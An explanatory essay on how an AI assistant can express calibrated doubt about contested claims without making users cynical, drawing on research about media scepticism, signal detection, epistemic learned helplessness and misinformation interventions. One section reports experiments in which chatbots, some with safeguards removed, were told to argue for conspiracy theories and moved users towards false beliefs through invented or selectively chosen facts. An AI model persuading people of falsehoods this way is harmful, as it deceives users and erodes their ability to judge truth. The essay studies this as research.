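# How an AI assistant should convey uncertainty about contested claims without making its users cynical

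## How does calibrated doubt differ from cynicism?

People often ask AI assistants about contested claims, meaning claims that a sizeable group of people disputes, whether or not the evidence is divided. An assistant can answer flatly, or it can hedge with words such as "probably" or "I think". A flat answer to an open question leaves the user surer than the evidence allows, while hedging every answer may leave the user thinking that nobody knows anything.

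Calibrated doubt means doubting each claim only as much as the evidence warrants. Cynicism is a general presumption that sources are unreliable or dishonest, regardless of the evidence about each one. A careful doubter and a cynic may both refuse to believe a dubious headline, but only the cynic would also refuse to believe one that is true and well supported.

### Four kinds of contested question

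How much doubt is right depends on why people disagree.

The evidence has settled the question of whether vaccines cause autism, but the public dispute continues. A World Health Organization (WHO) committee on vaccine safety examined the question repeatedly between 2002 and 2012 and found no support for a causal link, according to WHO's *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025). The committee met again in November 2025, reviewed 31 newer studies and reached the same conclusion, as UN News' *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025) records. Dolan (2026), in *Study of 2.5 million children finds no link*, describes a more recent analysis of health records, in which children who received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine before the age of two had no higher risk of an autism diagnosis. Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy’s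 Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, report that President Donald Trump ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines in August 2026 and publicly blamed the shots for rising autism, although more than a year of research under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had found no evidence of a link. The conclusion can still be revised, since no study can exclude an arbitrarily small effect, but reopening the question now requires new evidence, which a prominent person's disagreement does not provide.

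Economists disagree about whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. A higher wage makes each worker more expensive, which gives employers a reason to hire fewer. But where a few employers dominate a local labour market and hold pay down, a moderate rise may leave employment unchanged or even increase it. Economists understand both mechanisms well but disagree about how much each one matters at a given wage in a given place, so an honest answer has to include uncertainty about the size of the effect.

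Whether euthanasia should be legal depends partly on facts, such as whether safeguards protect patients from pressure by relatives. Yet two people could agree on every such fact and still disagree, because one gives more weight to a dying person's choice and the other to the protection of life. More research would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about values.

There is a factual answer to why one company bought another, but it is in board minutes, private messages and the memories of a few executives. Outsiders have little more than a press release, so even those who read all the public material carefully will still be guessing until a lawsuit or a leak makes the documents public.

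Many questions involve both facts and values. Whether schools should require the measles vaccine depends partly on vaccine safety, where the evidence is strong, and partly on how far the state may override parents, which is a matter of values. An assistant that expressed the same level of doubt about both parts would be wrong about at least one of them.

### Calibration and calibrated trust

Calibration is the match between a speaker's stated confidence and how often the speaker is right. Suppose an assistant makes 100 statements, each with 70% confidence. If it is well calibrated, about 70 of them are true. If only 50 are true, it was overconfident, and if 90 are true, it was underconfident. Nobody can judge calibration from a single statement, and even 100 give only a rough picture, because chance alone would often put a perfectly calibrated speaker's count anywhere from about 61 to 79.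 Calibration can also be measured only on questions whose answers someone can check, such as the vaccine question and, given enough evidence, the minimum-wage question. The euthanasia question is not one of these, because no later discovery will show whether "euthanasia should be legal" was true.

A speaker can be well calibrated without being useful. If half of 100 claims are true, a speaker who gives each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the listener tell which are true. A second speaker who gives 90% to fifty of the claims, 45 of which are true, and 10% to the other fifty, 5 of which are true, is just as well calibrated and far more informative. The second speaker would also score better under proper scoring rules, which reward honest probabilities. Permanent doubt can therefore pass a calibration test, but listeners also need the speaker's confidence to differ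 between claims.

A listener has calibrated trust when they rely on a source as much as its reliability warrants. For example, an assistant might be right about the dates of company takeovers 95% of the time and about the reasons for them 60% of the time. A user with calibrated trust would accept the dates and check the reasons. A user who has noticed only the overall record treats every answer as about 78% reliable, which matches the assistant's average accuracy but means trusting the dates too little and the reasons too much.

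### Scepticism and cynicism

Many surveys treated low trust in the media as one attitude, though some people distrust journalists because journalists make mistakes and others because they think journalists lie on purpose. *Constructive Skepticism, Dysfunctional Cynicism* (Quiring, Ziegele and colleagues, 2021) measured the two attitudes separately, in telephone interviews with 1,200 German adults in 2017. It describes a sceptic as someone who criticises the media's performance, knows its typical faults and tolerates them as long as they remain exceptions, and a cynic as someone who condemns the media's motives and rejects the whole institution.

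A simple survey item such as "the news media are biased" could not separate sceptics from cynics, because both agree with it. Quiring and colleagues therefore paired each criticism in the scepticism items with a redeeming judgement, for example that the media exaggerate some facts but on the whole try to be objective. The cynicism items described bad intent, such as a conspiracy between media and politicians to manipulate opinion. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement was 3.6 with the sceptical items and 2.5 with the cynical ones. A model with separate factors for scepticism, cynicism and trust fitted the answers better than any model that merged two of them. People who scored higher on scepticism trusted the media more (a standardised coefficient of 0.36), while those who scored higher on cynicism trusted them less (−0.30). Education predicted neither attitude, but disaffection with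 politics strongly predicted cynicism.

The link between scepticism and higher trust is tentative. Anyone who agrees that the media "on the whole" try to be objective has already expressed some trust, so the wording produces part of the link. The paper acknowledges that the scale needs more development, and a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether cynicism lowers trust or low trust causes cynicism. The evidence that scepticism and cynicism are separable is stronger than the evidence that scepticism goes with trust.

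The University of Kansas's *Study finds people more cynical toward news more likely to believe misinformation* summarises a survey of more than 1,000 people by American researchers. Respondents who were more cynical about the news were more likely to believe false statements about COVID-19 and politics, and so were respondents with high trust in the media. Scepticism, measured with items such as thinking about a news source before believing it, had no significant relationship with false beliefs. These are correlations, but they are evidence against the idea that cynics are hard to fool. A person can dismiss every newspaper and still believe a rumour from a friend. The results also suggest that describing oneself as a careful reader is not enough to avoid false beliefs.

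Tsfati and Barnoy (2025), in *Media Cynicism, Media Skepticism and Automatic Media Trust*, reject separate scales for cynicism and scepticism because they allow one person to score high on both, which seems illogical to them. They propose a single scale that runs from automatic rejection to automatic trust, with scepticism as the more deliberate attitude. In their studies, cynics and automatic trusters both judged the media by partisan reasoning, while sceptics' judgements were independent of their ideology. Under both the single-scale and two-scale accounts, the sceptic weighs the particular case, while the cynic has decided in advance. Tsfati and Barnoy offer a way to test whether a sceptic's trust varies more from story to story than a cynic's does.

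On the takeover question, a sceptic doubts the press release but would change their mind after seeing the board minutes, while a cynic would assume that somebody had doctored the minutes.

### Discernment and response bias

One can measure whether doubt responds to evidence by showing a reader 10 true headlines and 10 false ones and asking which they believe. Discernment is the share of true headlines the reader believes minus the share of false ones. Response bias is the reader's general readiness to believe or disbelieve, whatever the headline. For example, a reader might start out believing 7 of the true headlines and 4 of the false ones, and then change in one of two ways.

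| Reader | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Discernment | Correct judgements out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.3 | 13 |
| With better judgement | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.5 | 15 |
| With blanket doubt | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.3 | 13 |

Better judgement and blanket doubt both halve the number of false headlines the reader believes. But blanket doubt, unlike better judgement, also makes the reader reject two true headlines, and it leaves their ability to tell true from false unchanged.

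Psychologists often analyse such answers with signal detection theory, which assumes that a reader finds each headline more or less plausible and believes those above a certain threshold. If H is the share of true headlines believed, F is the share of false ones believed, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then sensitivity, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the threshold is c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2. For the starting reader, d′ is 0.78 and c is −0.14, a slight lean towards belief. Better judgement raises d′ to 1.37. Blanket doubt barely changes d′, to 0.84, but raises c to 0.42, a clear lean towards disbelief. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) add a further factor, myside bias, the tendency to accept what fits one's own views.

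The reader who doubts everything is the one to worry about, partly because the change is easy to miss. A researcher who tested only false headlines would see the same score, 2 out of 10, from a reader whose judgement had improved and from one who had begun to doubt everything, and would count both as successes.

The damage is also larger than an even mix of headlines suggests, because most news people see is reliable. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information*, estimate that misinformation makes up roughly 5% of people's news diet, based mainly on studies from the United States and Europe. Out of 100 headlines in that proportion, blanket doubt prevents one false belief and 19 true ones. Acerbi and colleagues made the same point with a simulation in which people accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation. Ending all belief in misinformation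 improved the overall balance of true and false beliefs about as much as raising acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point. A hand calculation from the same inputs gives a figure closer to 1.6 points, which doesn't change the conclusion.

That calculation counts every headline equally, but one false belief about a medicine can matter more than many true ones about football transfers. The claims people bring to an assistant may also be false more often than those they see in the news, since people tend to ask about claims they already doubt. Even so, if all mistakes are equally harmful, blanket doubt like that in the table gives more correct judgements only when more than half of the claims are false.

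Readers may already tend to doubt too much. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. On average, participants told true news from false quite well, but they were somewhat better at rejecting false headlines than at accepting true ones. They were also more sceptical of headlines that clashed with their politics, though no worse at telling which of these were true. The overall tendency towards doubt was small and may depend on how researchers choose headlines. Most of the experiments used false headlines that fact-checkers had identified. In three papers that took headlines from news outlets as they appeared, participants erred towards belief instead.

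People can doubt everything they read without feeling contempt for the media. *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* (2025) reports that students who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, a measure of thinking style, rated both true and false news as less reliable. People may also stop acting on arguments after learning that they cannot tell good ones from bad, which is called epistemic learned helplessness. In both cases, they may lose true beliefs along with false ones without thinking that anyone is lying.

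### False confidence and indiscriminate doubt

An assistant can fail its users in two opposite ways. One is false confidence, which means sounding surer than the evidence permits. An assistant does this when it states without qualification that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs, when it presents one likely motive for a takeover as the known motive, or when it gives a verdict on euthanasia in the tone it would use to state a boiling point. A user who relies on such answers becomes more certain than anyone should be.

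Indiscriminate doubt means hedging without regard to the evidence. The plainest example is an assistant that answers the vaccine question with "experts disagree" or "there are arguments on both sides". This is false balance, which means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. A subtler example is an assistant that answers the question correctly but adds the same cautions it attaches to everything else. Each caution may be defensible alone, but together they make the assistant resemble the speaker who gives every claim a 50% chance.

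Changing an assistant's tone on every topic to correct one of these failures tends to produce the other. If an assistant sounds too sure about the minimum wage, telling it to hedge more will also weaken its answer about vaccines, unless it hedges according to the evidence on each question. The same hedge on every answer cannot help users tell true claims from false ones. If it affects their beliefs at all, it can only make them more inclined to doubt all claims, as the blanket doubter does.

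## When is it reasonable to stop listening to arguments?

For someone who cannot tell good arguments from bad ones, refusing to be moved even by a good argument may be the best policy available, although it looks like a failure of reason. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made this case in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), which he reposted with small changes on Slate Star Codex in 2019.

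The essay begins with a friend of Alexander's who complained that many people lack the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought anyone who meets a valid argument should accept its conclusion, however unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander agreed at first, but decided a few hours later that this would be a terrible idea. He thought he could out-argue an uneducated person on most topics, and that specialists could do the same to him. People who believed every argument they couldn't answer would end up believing whatever the best debater they met wanted them to.

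He had learned this from reading pseudohistory when he was young. Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites the chronology of the ancient world, seemed obviously correct to him. So did the rebuttals, the replies to the rebuttals, and several more rounds after that. He stopped going back and forth when he read other fringe authors, who had equally overwhelming evidence for theories that contradicted one another. The story of Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit, so some of the arguments that had convinced him must be wrong. He concluded that his sense of being convinced was worthless in ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology believe. If someone offers him a brilliant new theory of the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

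Alexander limits this policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks less educated people need to apply it more widely, because otherwise any politician or dishonest salesman could talk them into anything. He also admits that the policy has a drawback, since only people who still take strange arguments seriously can discover that a belief everyone shares is false.

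### The experiments behind the phrase

The phrase "learned helplessness" comes from experiments on dogs in the 1960s. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) describes the central one, which used three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in one group could stop electric shocks by pressing a panel with their noses. Each dog in a second group was paired with one of these and received exactly the same shocks, but pressing the panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks. A day later the experimenters put every dog in a box where it could end a shock by jumping over a barrier. The dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks, or had received none, learned to jump, but six of the eight that had lacked control never escaped. Since those dogs had received the same shocks as their partners, the lack of control must have made the difference.

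Maier and Seligman proposed that the dogs had learned that relief was equally likely whatever they did, and expected the same in the new box. When he was younger, Alexander had similarly concluded that weighing arguments about ancient history made him no more likely to find the truth than ignoring them.

Maier and Seligman later reversed their theory, concluding in *Learned helplessness at fifty* (2016) that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged shock and that animals instead learn that they have control. A region at the front of the brain detects control and inhibits the brainstem neurons that produce the passivity. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, note that the original theory had also struggled to explain why the effect wore off after two or three days. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a commentary on the revision, objects that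 the evidence for it is still insufficient.

None of this is evidence about how people handle arguments, since Alexander borrowed only the name. The revision makes that name less apt, because he had learned his own helplessness. The dogs were also wrong to give up, since they could have jumped the barrier, whereas a reader may be right to give up, depending on how well they can tell true theories from false ones.

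### The argument in Bayes' rule

Alexander defends his policy in a single parenthesis. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, he writes, then the fact that an argument is convincing is no evidence at all, and he should keep the belief he started with. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, shows how this works:

P(true | convincing) = P(convincing | true) × P(true) / [P(convincing | true) × P(true) + P(convincing | false) × P(false)]

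Suppose a novice gives a fringe theory a 5% chance of being true before reading a book that defends it. The novice would find the book convincing with probability 0.9 if the theory were true and 0.85 if it were false, so being convinced should raise the novice's belief only to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.8075), or 5.3%. An expert who also started at 5% might be convinced with probability 0.9 if the theory were true but only 0.2 if it were false. Being convinced should raise the expert's belief to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.19), or 19%. A novice who also moved to 19% would be more than three times too confident.

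The expert also learns more when a case for a theory fails to convince. The expert's belief in the theory should then fall from 5% to 0.7%, but the novice's only to 3.4%. So a reader who cannot judge arguments has trouble ruling theories out as well as accepting them.

Most people do not know how often false theories would convince them. Alexander found out by reading several incompatible ones. He lists four rival explanations of the Flood that had each seemed practically proven to him. If at most one can be right, at least three are false. Someone who reads only one fringe author never gets this warning that false theories can convince them.

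The calculation treats an argument as either convincing or not, but readers can often check its claims too. A commenter on the 2013 essay, celandine13, replied that judging strange claims is not so hard. She checks a study's sample size, looks for arithmetic mistakes, and reads a scholarly paper or two. Any check that false theories often fail lowers the novice's 0.85. Alexander answered similar objections by saying that such checking is much easier in some fields than in others. For example, biologists have written point-by-point rebuttals of creationism, while historians rarely bother to answer pseudohistorians.

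### Whom to believe instead

A person who ignores arguments keeps whatever belief they started with, so the policy is only as good as that belief. The 5% in the example is sensible because it comes from trusting archaeologists. Alexander notes that in some circles it would sound weird to say astrology doesn't work, and people there would use the same defence to keep believing in it. Another commenter, komponisto, asked how anyone is supposed to know which guru to follow. Alexander concedes the difficulty in the 2013 version of the essay. *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, a book attacking mainstream advice on diet, had made a strong case that the medical establishment could be badly wrong, and he had no good way to decide whether its author was another Velikovsky.

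The philosopher Michael Huemer had already defended deference more systematically in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), which compares three ways for an ordinary person to approach a public controversy: adopt the view of most experts, suspend judgement, or weigh the evidence for oneself. If the experts agree, a person who weighs the evidence will either reach the same conclusion and gain nothing, or reach a different one, probably by mistake. If the experts disagree, people who know far more have failed to settle the question, so an amateur's answer deserves little trust. Huemer compares relying on experts or on oneself to choosing between two instruments, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%, where nobody would prefer the less reliable one just because it was their own eyes.

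Huemer doubts that combining the two methods would be an improvement, because he thinks people would give too much weight to their own impressions. He accepts that people must think for themselves about private decisions, on which no expert has published a view, and that they may do better than biased experts.

Huemer's reasoning implies that a layperson should accept the consensus that vaccines do not cause autism and suspend judgement about how much a given minimum wage affects employment. His advice works less well for euthanasia, because a poll of experts cannot decide how much weight a dying person's choice deserves. It also gives little help with hidden motives, as in the company takeover. Dentith (2018) argues in *Expertise and conspiracy theories* that alleged conspiracies, unlike the sciences, have no recognised body of experts.

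Ritola (2012), in *Critical Thinking is Epistemically Responsible*, replies that reasonable trust in authorities requires critical thinking. A person has to judge who counts as an expert, whether the experts agree, and whether they have a reason to mislead. This is a good objection to Huemer's strict separation of the strategies, but much of his advice still holds, because checking whether specialists agree about vaccines is far easier than checking their statistics.

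Neil Levy (2026), in *What should educators do about bad beliefs?*, goes further than Huemer in defending ordinary believers, arguing that even people who reject settled science are mostly reasoning well. Nobody can personally verify that vaccines are safe or that burning fossil fuels warms the climate, and scientists themselves rely on colleagues for most of what they know. Everyone therefore believes sources that seem competent and well disposed towards them. People who have good reason to distrust official sources, for instance because health authorities have mistreated their community, may reasonably turn to other sources and end up with false beliefs. Levy recommends making institutions more trustworthy and teaching people how science really works, including scientists' mistakes and mixed motives.

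Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, object that uncritical deference is still irrational. They imagine a cult whose leader predicts the end of the world and invents an excuse when it doesn't come, and they argue that the followers should notice. Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, answers that he never recommended uncritical deference, but he rejects the rule that people should discount anyone who seems to be making excuses, since climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of that. He thinks laypeople who believe they have caught the experts in an error should usually suspect themselves, and should conclude that the experts are wrong only with help from other experts. A careful follower who can't independently check the leader's credentials can still be wrong. Levy acknowledges how hard komponisto's question is, and the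 dispute leaves it without a general answer.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains how people get stuck in that position. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), he describes trust as a disposition not to question something, the way a climber doesn't keep questioning the rope. This saves attention but leaves people exposed when they trust the wrong thing. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), he describes groups that teach their members to distrust everyone outside. A member may then hear every outside argument and dismiss it as the work of a liar. To an observer, this looks much like Alexander's response to a new theory of the Bronze Age, but Alexander has a good reason to trust archaeologists, while the member may have no good reason to trust the group.

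### When helplessness spreads

Feeling unable to judge arguments about ancient history does most people almost no harm. The harm comes when someone who has been fooled in one field stops weighing arguments in any field, much as the dogs in the learned helplessness experiments stayed passive in a new box they could escape. That person would struggle to decide whether to take a job or sign a contract, since no expert consensus covers these decisions. They would also be unable to notice when a source they trust has become unreliable.

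If everyone stopped listening to arguments, errors in the consensus would go uncorrected. Simpson and Handfield argue that successful groups contain both people who defer and people who criticise. Levy agrees, but wants people to dissent mainly within the narrow field where they are competent.

Distrust can be similarly narrow. In *Bounded Distrust*, a later essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander discusses a misleading article about Karl Marx and Abraham Lincoln that some socialist historians had praised. Those historians studied other periods, so their praise was weak evidence about experts in general, and it gave no reason to doubt statisticians and election security specialists who judged, within their own field, that an election had been fair.

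### When an AI makes the argument

An AI assistant can put almost anyone in the position of Alexander's novice. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. That alone does not show whether people are easier to persuade of true claims than of false ones.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave ratings between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each one to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory. The median conversation lasted between five and ten minutes, and participants then rated their belief again. In every experiment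 except the third, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for something false.

| Experiment and model | Change in belief when the chatbot argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
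| 2: standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3: standard GPT-4o, told to argue only with accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the chatbot moved people towards a conspiracy theory about as far, on average, as it moved them away from one. But in the first experiment, large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. Of these people, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

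Participants' impressions of the chatbot did little to protect them from its arguments for conspiracy theories. They rated these arguments as stronger and more informative than its arguments against the theories, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after hearing the case for a theory than the case against it. They were more cautious about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, the proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after arguments against it, but rose by no more than 9 points after arguments for it, whichever model was used.

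Telling the chatbot to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against them almost unchanged. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the chatbot did not do so and often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14 points on average in those conversations. Even when the chatbot did promote the theory, it was less persuasive than before. The researchers recruited participants separately for each experiment, and those in the third were about eleven years younger on average, so the comparison was not strictly randomised. But a difference between the samples would not easily explain why only the arguments for conspiracy theories became less persuasive.

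The chatbot's arguments for conspiracy theories still increased belief when the share of plainly false claims in them fell from 23% to 6%. Costello and colleagues think the chatbot misled people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A user who checked each claim separately could find them all true and still accept a false conclusion.

GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, argued against the theories in 62.5% of the conversations where it was instructed to argue for them, and belief fell by 14 points. This shows that a developer can build a model that resists such instructions, although the other three models usually followed them.

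### Should users resist an AI's arguments?

These results support part of Alexander's case. Almost all the theories were false, and the chatbot without an accuracy instruction was about equally persuasive on either side. A user who feels convinced by such a chatbot has therefore learned very little about whether its conclusion is true.

But ignoring it would not have helped these participants. In the first experiment they started with an average belief of 55 in theories that were nearly all false. A participant who refused to listen would have kept their initial belief and missed the arguments that lowered others' belief by 12 points. Alexander could reasonably keep his original belief because he had taken it from archaeologists. These participants had no such basis for theirs, and would have done better to adopt the view of relevant specialists where there was one.

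Users can also consider how often an assistant argues for true claims and how often for false ones, which is better evidence than the quality of its arguments. Suppose an assistant argues for 95% of the true claims that people ask it about and 10% of the false ones. If it argues for a claim that a user gave a 5% chance, the user's belief should rise to 33%. If a hidden instruction makes it argue for the claim whether or not it is true, the user's belief should stay at 5%. Both figures hold however dull or brilliant the argument is. So it is rational to discount an AI's eloquence, and to give its conclusions more weight the better its record is, and less the more likely it is that someone with a stake in the answer wrote its instructions. Users will often find both hard to judge. Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the chatbot argued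 for, so whether their trust helped or hurt them depended on whether the chatbot told the truth.

Instead of refusing to listen, people can hear the other side. After the chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it might have misled them and had a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19 points, ending about 6 points below where it had started. The correction came immediately, so the result does not show what would happen to a false belief that someone had held for months. The swing also resembles Alexander's experience with Velikovsky, in which each new book persuaded him that the last had been wrong. No participant heard a persuasive false rebuttal after a true argument, so the experiments do not show whether people weighed the two cases or believed the one they heard last.

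## Does teaching people to doubt falsehoods make them doubt true claims too?

An assistant could try to protect its users from bad arguments by making them more suspicious. News organisations and social media companies have long tried this with misinformation, and researchers have found that it often makes people doubt true claims too. The added doubt is usually small, and in the one experiment below that measured it again later, it had disappeared within a week.

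### Fact-checks, tips and news coverage

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested three common ways of fighting misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They suspected that a flaw in each one made people doubt true information, so they also wrote a version of each without the flaw.

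A standard fact-check names the politician who made the false claim, which may lower trust in politicians and the media. The redesigned fact-check focused on the claim. Standard media literacy tips, such as Facebook's, explain how to spot fake news, while the redesigned tips explained how to spot bias, and so what balanced reporting looks like. Standard news coverage presents misinformation as a serious threat, and the redesigned coverage added that it is not widespread.

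The researchers randomly assigned people to one of these six messages or to a control group. Each message consisted of two posts on an imitation Facebook page. Participants then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones the researchers had made up, on a scale from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). The table shows how much each message changed the average rating compared with the control group. A dash means the change was not statistically significant.

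| Message | False claims, US | True claims, US | False claims, Poland | True claims, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check naming the politician (standard) | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-check of the claim (redesigned) | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Tips on spotting fake news (standard) | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips on spotting bias (redesigned) | – | −0.10 | – | −0.16 |
| Coverage of misinformation as a threat (standard) | −0.14 | −0.13 | – | −0.13 |
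| Coverage with context (redesigned) | −0.27 | −0.13 | – | −0.14 |

In Hong Kong, no message had a significant effect, though most changes were in the same direction. Hoes and colleagues suggest that the participants there, who were younger, may already have known more about misinformation.

The redesign did not solve the problem, because in almost every comparison the redesigned message had about the same effect as the standard one. The messages differed only subtly, and more than a third of participants failed a question that checked whether they had noticed what their message emphasised, but the results were the same among those who passed. The standard tips on fake news, which the researchers had expected to spread doubt, were the only message that did not significantly lower belief in true claims in either country.

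In the United States, the largest fall in belief in true claims was about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the largest fall in belief in false claims was a little over two-fifths. The Polish results can't be expressed in standard deviations because the paper reports averages and standard deviations for that sample that cannot occur on a scale from 1 to 4.

Only the two fact-checks improved discernment, the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones, and they did so only in the United States. In Poland, coverage that presented misinformation as a threat reduced discernment. For the other messages, the evidence was too weak to show whether discernment rose or fell.

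Most of the messages did not change participants' trust in journalists, scientists, fact-checkers, the government or three other institutions. People became more doubtful about particular statements without thinking worse of those who make them, which is closer to blanket doubt than to cynicism. When the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, all the effects, helpful and harmful, had disappeared.

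News coverage of misinformation may damage trust more than this experiment suggests. In the lecture slides *The Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Hoes summarises separate research with Clemm von Hohenberg and other colleagues (2025), in which such coverage lowered trust in the sources people need to check false claims.

### General warnings and specific corrections

A fact-check tells readers that one claim is false, whereas a general warning tells them that any claim might be. Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023), in *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?*, compared the two in an experiment with 1,305 Americans. Participants read one of the following:

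- an article containing misinformation
- the same article followed by a fact-check
- a warning that misinformation is everywhere
- a public service announcement explaining that misinformation is dangerous but fairly rare
- an unrelated article about the restoration of a painting

Everyone then rated the credibility of four news headlines from 0 to 100. All four were true, though the researchers did not say so.

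People who had read the warning, or only the misinformation, found the true headlines less credible than people who had read about the painting did. People who had read the misinformation and then the fact-check gave about the same ratings as the painting group. The fact-check may have cancelled the harm done by the misinformation, so the result does not show that a fact-check on its own would have no side effects. Van der Meer and colleagues suggest that the fact-check made the threat of misinformation less prominent in readers' minds.

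People who read the reassuring announcement rated the headlines as more credible than those who read the warning or the misinformation did, but no more credible than the painting group did. Reassurance may therefore be most useful to people who would otherwise hear only that misinformation is everywhere.

The researchers ran the experiment with two topics, partly to see whether doubt spreads between subjects. For half the participants, the misinformation denied that humans cause climate change, and all the headlines were about the climate, so a reader who doubted them might simply have believed the misinformation. For the other half, the misinformation alleged that a small elite controls the media, and the headlines covered climate change, politics, science and health. Lower ratings of these headlines would be better evidence of general suspicion. The effect of misinformation did not differ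 significantly between the topics, but it came mainly from the participants who had read about the climate, so the evidence that one false article makes people doubt unrelated news is weak.

Every headline in the experiment was true, so it also cannot show whether the warning would have helped people reject false ones. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) cites an experiment by Clayton and colleagues (2020) that used both true and false headlines. In that experiment, a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in both.

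How people respond to warnings may also depend on how much they already trust the media. *Striking the balance between fake and real* compared general warnings with warnings about a specific topic, in messages that also mentioned how much honest information there is. Neither kind of warning had a direct overall effect on people's ability to tell true from false. However, some participants believed misinformation less while others doubted accurate information more, and their existing trust in the media played a key role in this. Warnings can therefore help some people and harm others even when their average effect is zero.

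### Do games against misinformation work?

Another approach is to train people before they meet a false claim. Psychologists call this prebunking or inoculation. Like a vaccine, it exposes people to a weakened form of what it is meant to protect them from, in this case manipulation. In *Bad News*, for instance, a browser game that takes about 15 minutes, the player runs a fake news site and gains followers using six techniques, including impersonating other accounts, stirring up anger and spreading conspiracy theories. Its developers hoped that players would then recognise the same techniques in real posts.

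Early evaluations of the game *Bad News* found that players rated false posts as less reliable after playing. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham objected that general suspicion would have the same effect. They reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, using receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, which separates discernment (the ability to tell true posts from false ones) from response bias (a general tendency to rate posts as true or as false).

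ROC analysis uses the whole rating scale instead of a single division between belief and disbelief. The analyst chooses a cut-off, calculates the share of true posts and the share of false posts rated at or above it, and repeats this for every point on the scale. Plotting the first share against the second gives a curve. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen true post has a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 means guessing, and an area of 1 means perfect discrimination. Suppose a player rates every true post 5 and every false post 3 before the game, then 4 and 2 after it. The player now trusts false posts less, which was the aim of the game, but the area is still 1.

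Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found this pattern in the real data. When the true and false items were comparable, neither game made players better at telling them apart. Players just became more inclined to call everything false.

In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) reached the same conclusion with new data. They repeated an evaluation by Basol and colleagues (2020), in which participants rated 18 false tweets and only three true ones. With so few true tweets, a loss of belief in true news would have been hard to detect. Four teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria in Canada each ran their own version with 24 false tweets and eight true ones. In total, 353 students rated the tweets before and after playing either *Bad News* or *Tetris*.

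Playing the game *Bad News* reduced belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in true tweets by 0.51. One of the four teams found a slightly larger effect on false tweets. Across all four, however, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well players told true tweets from false ones, did not change, and the evidence favoured no effect by about eight to one. Three-quarters of the tweets were false, which gave participants some reason to become suspicious, but this can't fully explain the result because participants who played *Tetris* saw the same mixture and became only slightly more doubtful.

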